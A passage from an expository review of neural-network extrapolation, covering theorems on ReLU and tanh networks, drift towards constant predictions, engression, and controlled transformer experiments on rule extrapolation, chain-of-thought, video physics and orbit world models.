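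In their summary of the theorem, this levelling begins at the border of the training domain, but the proof concerns inputs far from the data and does not establish where it begins. The function tanh(x/100) is almost a straight line for x between −1 and 1. At x = 50, it is still 0.46, against 0.50 for the line, and it does not reach 0.99 until x is above 260. A tanh network might therefore follow a trend correctly for some distance beyond its training data before it flattens.

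Dakhmouche and Gorji also tested networks that add together several smaller networks of different depths. On a sine wave, this cut the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082. On the tanh function, which the ordinary network already continued well, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. The modified network is still a sum of functions that each level off, so it must level off too and can improve predictions only within a limited distance of the data.

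### Drift towards a constant

Images and text can be unfamiliar to a network without having unusually large numerical values. For example, a photograph taken in fog or a drawing of a dog has pixel values in the same range as any other picture. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied such inputs and found that networks' predictions tend to move towards a constant answer as inputs become less familiar.

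The constant is close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. For a model that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training values. Always giving this answer would classify images poorly, but it avoids unjustified confidence.

Kang and colleagues tested the pattern on eight image and text datasets, with several types of network and three ways of measuring error during training. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate small model to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the predictions generally came to the constant. One group of networks also estimated the uncertainty of their predictions, and these estimates rose on unfamiliar inputs. This rules out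 the explanation that all the outputs shrink towards zero.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues propose that, after training, the weights respond strongly to a small set of directions, which familiar inputs share. In their account, the representations of unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers, and the biases come to dominate the output. When the researchers replaced the representation in a late layer with zeros, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant guess.

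The mathematical analysis supports this account in a simplified setting, but it does not establish how far an input must be from the training data before the drift begins in a real network. The paper also reports exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a network fail. These alterations may work because they line up with directions to which the weights respond.

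The drift can be useful. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of eleven actions: naming one of ten classes, or declining to answer. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong class cost 4, and declining earned 0. A blind guess at a class is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average, so the best constant prediction favours declining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network declined more and more often. An ordinary classifier has no such option in its training labels and kept naming classes.

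### Why growth and drift are compatible

At first sight, drift to a constant seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' straight lines, which can rise without limit. But the two findings concern different ways of leaving the training data, as a very small network can show. Suppose it has two inputs, and its training points all have x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ = 0. It has learned the function

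output = 3 + 2x₁,

which it can compute with two ReLU units and a bias of 3. The average training output is also 3, so the bias is the best constant guess.

As we move outwards along the direction that varied in training, the output grows in a straight line, reaching 13 at (5, 0). The input (0, 1) is no larger than the training inputs but points in a new direction. The learned feature is absent there, and the output is 3. The output stays at 3 farther along this direction, which Xu and colleagues' theorem allows because a constant output is a line with slope 0.

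Xu and colleagues' result describes inputs that grow without limit along a fixed ray. Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content, and their mathematical analysis assumes that no input vector is longer than 1. A ReLU classifier could therefore become less confident when shown a strange image, but multiplying all the pixel values by 1,000 could make it more confident, because the differences between its class scores would usually grow.

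Neither behaviour means the network has learned the rule, because a straight line is correct beyond the data only if the true function is straight, and a constant is correct only if the answer happens to equal the average. These theorems are also about networks simpler than transformers. Researchers have mainly used experiments to study how transformers behave on unfamiliar tasks.

### Guarantees from built-in structure

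Several theorems guarantee correct extrapolation, but each assumes something about the function or the data. One approach builds part of the answer into the network. Wu and colleagues study networks that multiply the outputs of their units together, so their predictions outside the training range follow a polynomial instead of a straight line. With one input, no biases and one multiplication, such a network can only compute a multiple of x² on each side of zero. One example at x = 1 and another at x = −1 are therefore enough to determine the function y = x² everywhere, and the network correctly gives 9 at x = 3.

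Wu and colleagues state a similar theorem for quadratic functions of many inputs, using one training example on each side of the origin along each axis. The theorem cannot hold for every quadratic, because x₁ × x₂ is zero at all of those points and the examples therefore cannot distinguish it from the function that is zero everywhere. The theorem needs examples in which several inputs are non-zero at once.

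Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to graph neural networks, which process points connected by links, such as towns connected by roads. One way to find the shortest route from a starting town to every other town is to repeat the update

distance to town A = the minimum, over neighbouring towns B, of (distance to B + length of the road from B to A).

A standard graph network adds up information from the neighbours, so its trained parts have to approximate the minimum, which is not a linear function. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained parts only need to add two numbers, a linear function that ReLU networks can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues tested this on shortest paths and two other tasks. With suitable architectures, inputs and training data, the networks predicted well on graphs whose sizes, structures and link lengths were not in the training data. For graphs like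 the training ones, a standard network can approximate the minimum, so it doesn't need to be built in. The drawback of this approach is that someone has to know which operation to build in.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, consider new combinations of familiar parts. They note that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the support without further assumptions. Their theorem applies to models that add up separate functions of separate inputs,

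f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

where each function can have any shape. Such a model can extrapolate if each input on its own has roughly the same distribution in training and testing, even if the combinations are very different. The inputs must also vary independently enough in training. If x₁ and x₂ always rose and fell together, the data could not show which of them was responsible for a change in the output.

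With this structure, a model trained on the two-digit sums from earlier would get 57 + 68 right. It learns one function for the units digits and another for the tens digits. It has met 7 + 8 in the units column and 5 + 6 in the tens column, though never together, and it adds their contributions:

15 + 110 = 125.

The same model would fail at multiplication, because each digit's effect on the product depends on the other digits. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized".

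In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive different conditions for extrapolation, which depend on how smooth the data manifold is and how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

### Using noise to see past the edge

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, found a situation in which ordinary training data already contain information about the function beyond the support. Most statistical models assume that random noise affects the output:

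y = g(x) + noise.

Shen and Meinshausen instead assume that it affects the input before the function g applies:

y = g(x + noise).

Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs lie between 1 and 2, and noise between −1 and 1 is added to each input before g is applied. At x = 2, g receives values from 1 to 3, so the outcomes range from 1 to 9. The highest outcomes show the value of g near 3, even though no training input is above 2. If the noise were added to the output instead, the outcomes at x = 2 would range from 3 to 5 and would contain no information about g(3).

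Ordinary regression discards this information because it fits only the average outcome at each input. Engression trains a neural network to generate random outcomes whose whole distribution matches the data. Shen and Meinshausen prove that this allows correct extrapolation if g always rises or always falls, and that fitting only the mean or a single quantile does not under the same assumptions. More noise helps because the outcomes then reflect values of g farther past the edge of the training inputs.

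This is consistent with the limit on learners, because two functions that differ between 2 and 3 would now produce different training data. In the example, engression would still have no information about g beyond 3. The guarantee also depends on where the noise enters, which the person using the method may not know. Shen and Meinshausen report that their assumption about the noise suited many of the real datasets they tried. They show that engression falls back to a linear fit when the assumption is false, which they consider a useful baseline compared with the arbitrarily large errors of ordinary regression.

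*Progression* (2024) also relies on assumptions about the distributions of the inputs and the noise, rather than an explicit form for the function. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, to approximate how the output depends on the input at the edge of the data.

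## Controlled experiments on transformers given unfamiliar tasks

When a commercial language model solves an unusual problem, outsiders usually cannot tell how new the problem was to the model, because they do not know what text it was trained on. Researchers avoid this by training transformers from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know exactly which inputs the training distribution covers and can test the model on inputs just outside it.

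In these experiments, transformers usually do very well on inputs that the training distribution covers. On other inputs, they sometimes combine familiar parts correctly, especially after training on many different combinations. They mostly fail when a speed or a length goes beyond the range in the training data.

### New functions in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied a numerical version of this in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. Each training sequence listed inputs x and values f(x) for one randomly chosen function f. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on about a billion such sequences, and it learned to predict each value from the pairs before it.

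The functions came from known families, including weighted sums of 20 inputs and weighted sums in which only two of the 20 weights were non-zero. Sixteen examples cannot determine 20 unknown weights, but they can be enough to find the two non-zero weights if the learner assumes that the rest are zero. A transformer trained on an equal mix of the families did about as well on each family as one trained on that family alone, and its performance was close to the best possible. It was in effect using the examples to work out which family applied. A transformer trained only on functions with two non-zero weights did poorly on functions with 20, although both families are linear.

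Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained transformers on a mix of straight lines and cosine waves. The model continued both kinds of curve well. But when the examples came from a weighted average of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. Its predictions also broke down for waves of extreme frequency. The training distribution technically included these frequencies, but the model had almost no data on them. Training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 in a billion sequences would have a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

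Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, offer an explanation of when such predictions succeed. The best average prediction, given the examples in the prompt, is

prediction at x = sum over all training functions f of (probability of f given the examples) × f(x).

Training pushes the network towards this weighted average, which need not be one of the training functions. For instance, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer only on functions with a single sudden jump. Given examples along a sloping line, it predicted a nearly smooth curve, because an average of many jumps in different places is smooth. Another transformer, trained on sloping lines and level waves, correctly predicted a slightly sloping wave. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model had failed on this kind of combination.

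This kind of success depends on uncertainty about which function applies, so more examples can undo it. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a model limited to two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose the model is given tosses of a fair coin. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the 60% coin is about twice as probable as the 30% coin, so the model's prediction, an average of the two coins weighted by their probabilities, is 0.498, close to the correct 0.5. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the 60% coin is about 800 times as probable, and the prediction is 0.60. Predictions for a sloping wave are likewise accurate at first, then settle on a wrong function as examples accumulate.

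This may partly explain why the two groups got different results. Müller and colleagues added enough noise to their data to leave real doubt about which function applied. Yadlowsky and colleagues mainly used exact values, though they report similar results with noise, so the disagreement is not fully resolved.

The formula gives no prediction for inputs outside the support, where the network's behaviour can depend on the random seed. Müller and colleagues showed this by training 100 small fully connected networks to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All 100 learned both answers, but their outputs varied widely for inputs between 0 and 1, which are outside the support. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs put some data in that gap and made the networks' outputs much more consistent with each other.

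The transformers became unreliable even before the prompts left the support of the training distribution. As the examples in a prompt became less probable under that distribution, the predictions moved from the ideal average towards the value of the nearest example.

### Rules that the test loss leaves undecided

Language experiments can show the same thing with strings of letters. Consider a language whose valid strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it: a string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and every a comes before every b. The prompt bbaab already breaks the ordering rule, but a model could still satisfy the counting rule by adding one more a. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the term rule extrapolation for following one rule when the prompt has broken another.

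The usual measure of a language model's quality cannot detect this ability. The test loss is

loss = − sum over all strings s of p(s) × log q(s),

where p(s) is the probability of the string in the data and q(s) is the probability the model gives it. Any string that starts with bbaab has p(s) = 0 and adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model does with it. As with the functions that agree throughout the training range, more data of the same kind cannot settle the matter.

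Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on this language and gave them prompts that broke the ordering rule. On average over 20 seeds, 43.7% of the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's, compared with 0% for untrained networks. They then trained two more models, one with extra examples that encouraged rule extrapolation and one with extra examples that discouraged it. All three kinds of model had the same test loss but very different rates of rule extrapolation.

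Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, and Mamba, a newer design that also keeps a running summary. The table shows how often completions followed one rule when the prompt had already broken the other. "Chance" means picking every token at random.

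| Remaining rule | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Square brackets paired, nesting optional | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

The three designs had similar test losses within each language. In the two languages that require equal numbers of letters, the transformer had the highest loss but extrapolated best. The figures somewhat overstate performance, because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy for each run.

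The transformer's 45% in the top row is an average over five seeds with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so some runs must have followed the rule almost always and others hardly ever. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was only 39%, even though its test loss was almost the same as the LSTM's. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers have difficulty telling whether a count is odd or even.

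No training example rewards rule extrapolation, so where it occurs, it must come from inductive bias. Mészáros and colleagues found that a transformer learning the language of a's and b's picked up the easier rule first, then narrowed its outputs to strings that also satisfied the other rule. They argue that an ideal learner would extend the simplest rules that fit the data, another version of Occam's razor.

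### New combinations of familiar operations

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this helps transformers with unfamiliar tasks. The tasks used two operations on strings of letters. A rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and told to rotate and then shift, the model had to write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

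Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four ordered pairs that two operations can form, then tested them on the fourth, two shifts in a row. The models got every string right on the pairs from training. On the new pair, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct answer only 0.01% of the time.

In the training data, a rotation always followed an initial shift, much as the last digit never varied in Marcus's copying task. The models reproduced the closest sequence from training, shifting correctly and then rotating instead of shifting again.

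Even the 0.01% was a coincidence, because a rotation and a shift give the same result for a few strings, such as ANAN. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

Another test shows why to check a model's steps as well as its answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models only on rotating and then shifting, and tested them on shifting and then rotating. Every final answer was right, but every intermediate string was wrong, because the models still rotated first and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When they replaced rotation with reversal, for which the order does matter, accuracy on the opposite order fell to zero.

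Models trained on strings of letters from A to M also could not process strings of letters from N to Z. One model, asked to shift NNNQ, returned AACE instead of NNQN. This fits Lazić and colleagues' finding that transformers have trouble with symbols absent from training. Exact accuracy also fell to zero when familiar letters appeared in unfamiliar orders.

These results do not rule out that transformers can combine operations in new ways. The training data contained only two operations and three pairs of them, which is little evidence that the operations are separate parts that can occur in any order. Experiments with more combinations have had better results.

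### New combinations and new speeds in videos

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained transformers to continue short simulated videos of simple shapes moving according to the laws of mechanics. They tested new combinations of objects separately from new ranges of speeds and sizes. Because they controlled the simulator, they knew exactly which combinations, speeds and sizes were in the training data.

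In the simplest test, a ball moved at constant speed. The model saw three frames, enough to determine the speed, and had to generate the rest of the 32-frame video. The researchers then compared the ball's speed in the generated frames with its true speed. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model they tested on all three kinds of motion had an average error of 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since measuring speed in the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427.

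The correct prediction was to keep the speed the same, but training on more data from the same range did not reliably reduce the error outside that range. For a medium-sized model, this error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. Making the model larger did not help either. The same pattern appeared for colliding balls and for balls falling along a curve.

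New combinations of objects gave a more encouraging result. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars. This allows 70 combinations, of which the researchers kept 10 for testing. The model generated physically implausible videos in 67% of the tests after training on 6 combinations, and in 10% after training on 60.

The 6 training combinations were chosen so that every pair of object types interacted in at least one of them, but this was not enough for the model to predict scenes with four objects reliably. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But since a hundredfold increase in videos did little to improve predictions for balls moving at unfamiliar speeds, variety probably mattered.

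Further tests suggested that the models copied similar training examples instead of applying a general law. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model shown a slow ball could make it reverse direction for no physical reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square could turn it into a ball. Across such tests, colour most strongly influenced which training example the model imitated, followed by size, speed and shape.

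Newer video models generate far more realistic scenes, but *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that they still capture patterns that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, without enforcing physical laws.

### Longer inputs and more steps

A transformer processes all the tokens in its input together, so it uses position encodings to mark each token's place in the sequence. If no training string has more than four letters, the network never learns how to process a letter in fifth place. It may also learn to find information at particular distances, which change when the input gets longer.

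For example, when 57 + 68 is split into one token per character, the two units digits are three tokens apart. In 157 + 268, they are four apart. A network that has learned to combine digits three tokens apart adds two-digit numbers correctly but pairs the wrong digits when the numbers are longer.

One remedy is to give digits in the same column the same position number, so that the rule for finding matching digits is the same at every length. The training data must still cover the position numbers that longer sums will use, for example by starting the count at a different number each time. In a 2024 study by Cho and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, arithmetic generalised well only when the position encodings reflected the structure of the task. The researchers had to know that structure in advance, as researchers must when they build in operations to help graph networks extrapolate.

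Zhao and colleagues tested whether models could handle letter strings of unfamiliar lengths. Models trained on four-letter strings got every four-letter test right but failed every test with two, three, five or six letters. When told to rotate and then shift the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV, which has four letters like its training strings, instead of TYYDV.

The models also failed on shorter strings, so untrained positions cannot be the whole explanation. In a three-letter string, the symbol for the first operation is in the fourth position, where the training data always had a letter. Padding every training input to the same total length with filler tokens did not help, but accuracy improved when the researchers joined the training strings together and cut them into segments, which exposed the models to a range of lengths.

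Writing out intermediate steps can make a long problem easier by breaking it into short ones that resemble the training data. For instance, a network that adds one column at a time and writes down each carry only has to add a few digits at each step. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which more detailed steps improved performance on unfamiliar problems.

But the network must also carry out the right number of steps, which it may learn from the training data instead of from the instructions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step problems. One model should have rotated AABD once to get NNOQ. Instead, it wrote a longer sequence ending in AABD, the result of rotating twice. Models trained on a mix of one-step and two-step problems could learn both, but for a fixed amount of data, more practice on one made them worse at the other.

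### Changes in format

Zhao and colleagues also changed the form of the questions by inserting meaningless tokens, deleting tokens or replacing them. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and insertions reduced it the most. Changes to the letters or the operation symbols reduced accuracy much more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. If a meaningless token replaces a letter, no method can recover the letter, and deleting an operation changes the problem. Insertions are a fairer test because they keep all the original information, although a model that has never seen the inserted token has had no chance to learn to ignore it.

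### How far a few new examples repair the failures

Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned their models on some of the cases the models had got wrong. The models needed very few examples to learn a new pair of operations. Accuracy rose quickly once the new pair made up about 0.015% of the data, which would be about 69 examples if the percentage is of all possible four-letter strings.

The fine-tuning examples were too few to cover hundreds of thousands of strings, so the repair must have carried over to strings they did not include. The models presumably reused operations they had already learned and only needed to learn when to apply them, which is better than memorising the corrected cases.

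When the problem was an unfamiliar arrangement of letters, fine-tuning helped if the new examples closely resembled the test strings, but accuracy stayed at its lowest level when the two differed by three edits, such as three replaced letters. A model could also learn to give the correct answer while its written steps were still wrong.

Larger models learned the new cases faster, but they failed in the same way on tests that went beyond what the fine-tuning examples covered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is a patch that slightly enlarges the region where the model works. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, though fine-tuning made the models work on far more cases than the examples included.

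### From small models to large ones

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected to drawing conclusions about large language models from these experiments. He described the model as having about 600,000 weights and argued that reasoning may only emerge in much larger ones. The revised paper reports similar failures in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. This answers much of the objection about size, but even the largest model learned only from transformed strings of letters. Such data lacks the variety of a language model's pretraining data, and greater variety seems to have helped the video models with new combinations.

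Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, with about 8 billion and 14 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, both models gave random answers to the letter problems. Afterwards, they got every familiar problem right but did badly on most unfamiliar ones.

| Exact accuracy after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems | 100% | 100% |
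| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

This shows that extensive pretraining does not prevent narrow fine-tuning from producing a brittle model. It is weaker evidence about how well pretrained models reason on their own. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, more than six times the number of possible four-letter strings. This much practice on two-step problems may itself have taught the models to always take two steps.

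Goedecke also argued that the letter problems involve computation, not reasoning, because each one has a fixed procedure. Models trained to reason in ordinary language often switch approaches when the first one runs into a problem. Zhao and colleagues' task offers no choice of approach, so it cannot test whether such self-correction helps with unfamiliar problems.

He also complained that the paper does not compare the models with people, who also make mistakes outside their areas of expertise. Mészáros and colleagues did make a small, informal comparison. People who had seen three example strings did better than chance at rule extrapolation, but the LSTM outperformed them on even numbers of a's, and the transformer on equal numbers of a's and b's.

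Zhao and colleagues support their general conclusion with a theorem that applies to models of any size:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × D + a term for sampling error.

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and D measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If every test input is outside the support, D is 1 and the formula's upper bound on the error is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem is therefore consistent with any result outside the support, including perfect accuracy, and the evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

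If even one small transformer reaches a low test loss but breaks the rule behind its data, then low test loss does not guarantee that a network has learned the rule. Small models also let researchers change one feature of the training data at a time, such as the range of sequence lengths, and measure the effect.

These experiments cannot show how often a large model will fail, because that depends on which problems are unfamiliar to it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this for commercial models, whose training data are not public. Even with the data, it would be hard to separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues could define a function halfway between a line and a wave, but they note that it is much less clear what would count as a combination of two tasks in ordinary language.

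## Tests of whether accurate models have learned the underlying rule

Researchers can also test whether a network that predicts accurately has learned the rule behind its data. The history of astronomy shows that accurate prediction is possible without knowing the underlying rule. Kepler predicted the planets' positions very precisely by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force and motion that also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's laws.

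### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted each planet would stay where it was. At 100 steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

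According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network were already computing this force to predict orbits, it should need few examples to learn to output it. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the orbits of our own solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. The examples were sufficient in principle, because a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well by comparing each point with the two most similar labelled ones.

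The researchers then fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

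The force in the cosine formula does not depend on distance. When applied to the simple method's predictions, the same procedure returned Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment is better evidence that the network lacked Newton's law than that it contained five other laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no short formula, a search for one can easily return a different poor fit each time.

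They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not mention that the numbers were forces. The masses do not change during an orbit, so the force is a fixed number divided by the square of the distance between the planet and its sun, and one known force is enough to work out that number. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training text, but they did not reliably recognise it in the data. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

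### The inductive bias probe

A network might have learned the structure of a problem but still have trouble predicting force, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It gives the network so few examples that its other predictions depend mainly on its inductive bias.

The researcher first specifies a possible world model: a set of states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. In the orbit problem, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then creates many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each. Finally, the researcher compares the copies' extrapolations with those of an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state.

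For orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Unlike the oracle, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for those in very similar states.

The method is easier to follow in a simpler problem that they also tested. A marker starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and each move takes it left, takes it right or leaves it in place. The input is the list of moves and the state is the marker's current square. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. Each small dataset labels every square 0 or 1 at random, and the probe measures two things:

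respecting state = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

Both scores are averages over many pairs of inputs and many datasets. Both are needed because a network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes states. Two different squares receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would often give them the same answer. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

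They ran the same test on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping each other's. The input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the board position.

| Network | Squares: respecting | Squares: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
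| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All the pretrained networks predicted legal moves 100% of the time for the row of squares and more than 99% of the time for Othello. Yet pretraining on 20 million Othello games did not raise either of the transformer's scores.

The transformer also did worse than the other designs on the row of squares, probably because it can use the whole list of moves for every prediction and never has to store the marker's position itself. An LSTM or Mamba has to keep that position in its running summary.

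Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal moves. In the row of squares, the three middle squares allow the same moves, and in Othello, different boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones, and the other designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. One would expect this from pretraining that only rewards predicting the next move.

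Despite its low probe scores, the transformer had evidently learned a lot about the board in pretraining. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer questions about positions, it identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without pretraining. It also did better at judging whether a player had more discs in the top or bottom half (96.5% against 85.5%). Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such questions, although the correlation ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question and the measure. The probe shows that the transformer did not use the board by default when learning a new task from only 100 examples with arbitrary labels.

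### Changing the training to recover Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed and found ways to change the result. One problem was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of 768 numbers. These lists were random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins had lists no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the axis.

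Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its 768 numbers in the trained network with a linear formula. The best formula had an R² of only 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity. This may overstate the problem, because the network predicted positions very accurately and must have encoded them in some form. They acknowledge that the network might contain a map that a linear formula cannot recover.

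In a simpler test with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The researchers instead gave the network the coordinates themselves. Because the network uses each predicted position as an input for the next prediction, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins, whatever the size of the training set.

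Even then, Newton's law did not emerge until Liu and colleagues restricted how far back the network could look. For short time steps, Newtonian motion approximately follows

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

where the acceleration comes from the sun's gravity. Two positions are enough to predict the next one, provided that the network can work out the acceleration. When the network received only the last two positions, a linear formula could recover the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, the figure was about 0.9.

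The network with 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's description. Its activations encoded the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the network with two positions. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Someone who chose between the two networks by prediction error would have rejected the one that computed forces.

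Fitting an ellipse correctly predicts the path of a planet that orbits a single sun undisturbed. The prediction would be wrong if a passing star pulled the planet off course, but a network that computed forces correctly could in principle add the star's pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks need this kind of understanding to extrapolate far beyond their training data, but they did not test this. They measured only what a linear formula could recover from the activations and did not run Vafa and colleagues' probe on their networks. Their simulated suns also all had the same gravitational strength, so the networks could not learn how force depends on mass.

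Liu and colleagues describe their changes as general assumptions about smoothness and locality, not as physics. But they chose a window of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study that built in more physics. In that 2023 study, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a graph network, which then recovered the law of gravitation from orbits.

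### Two networks that draw the same skull

The orbit networks differed in their prediction errors as well as their activations. But in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks with practically identical outputs. Each network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour.

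One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Visitors had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

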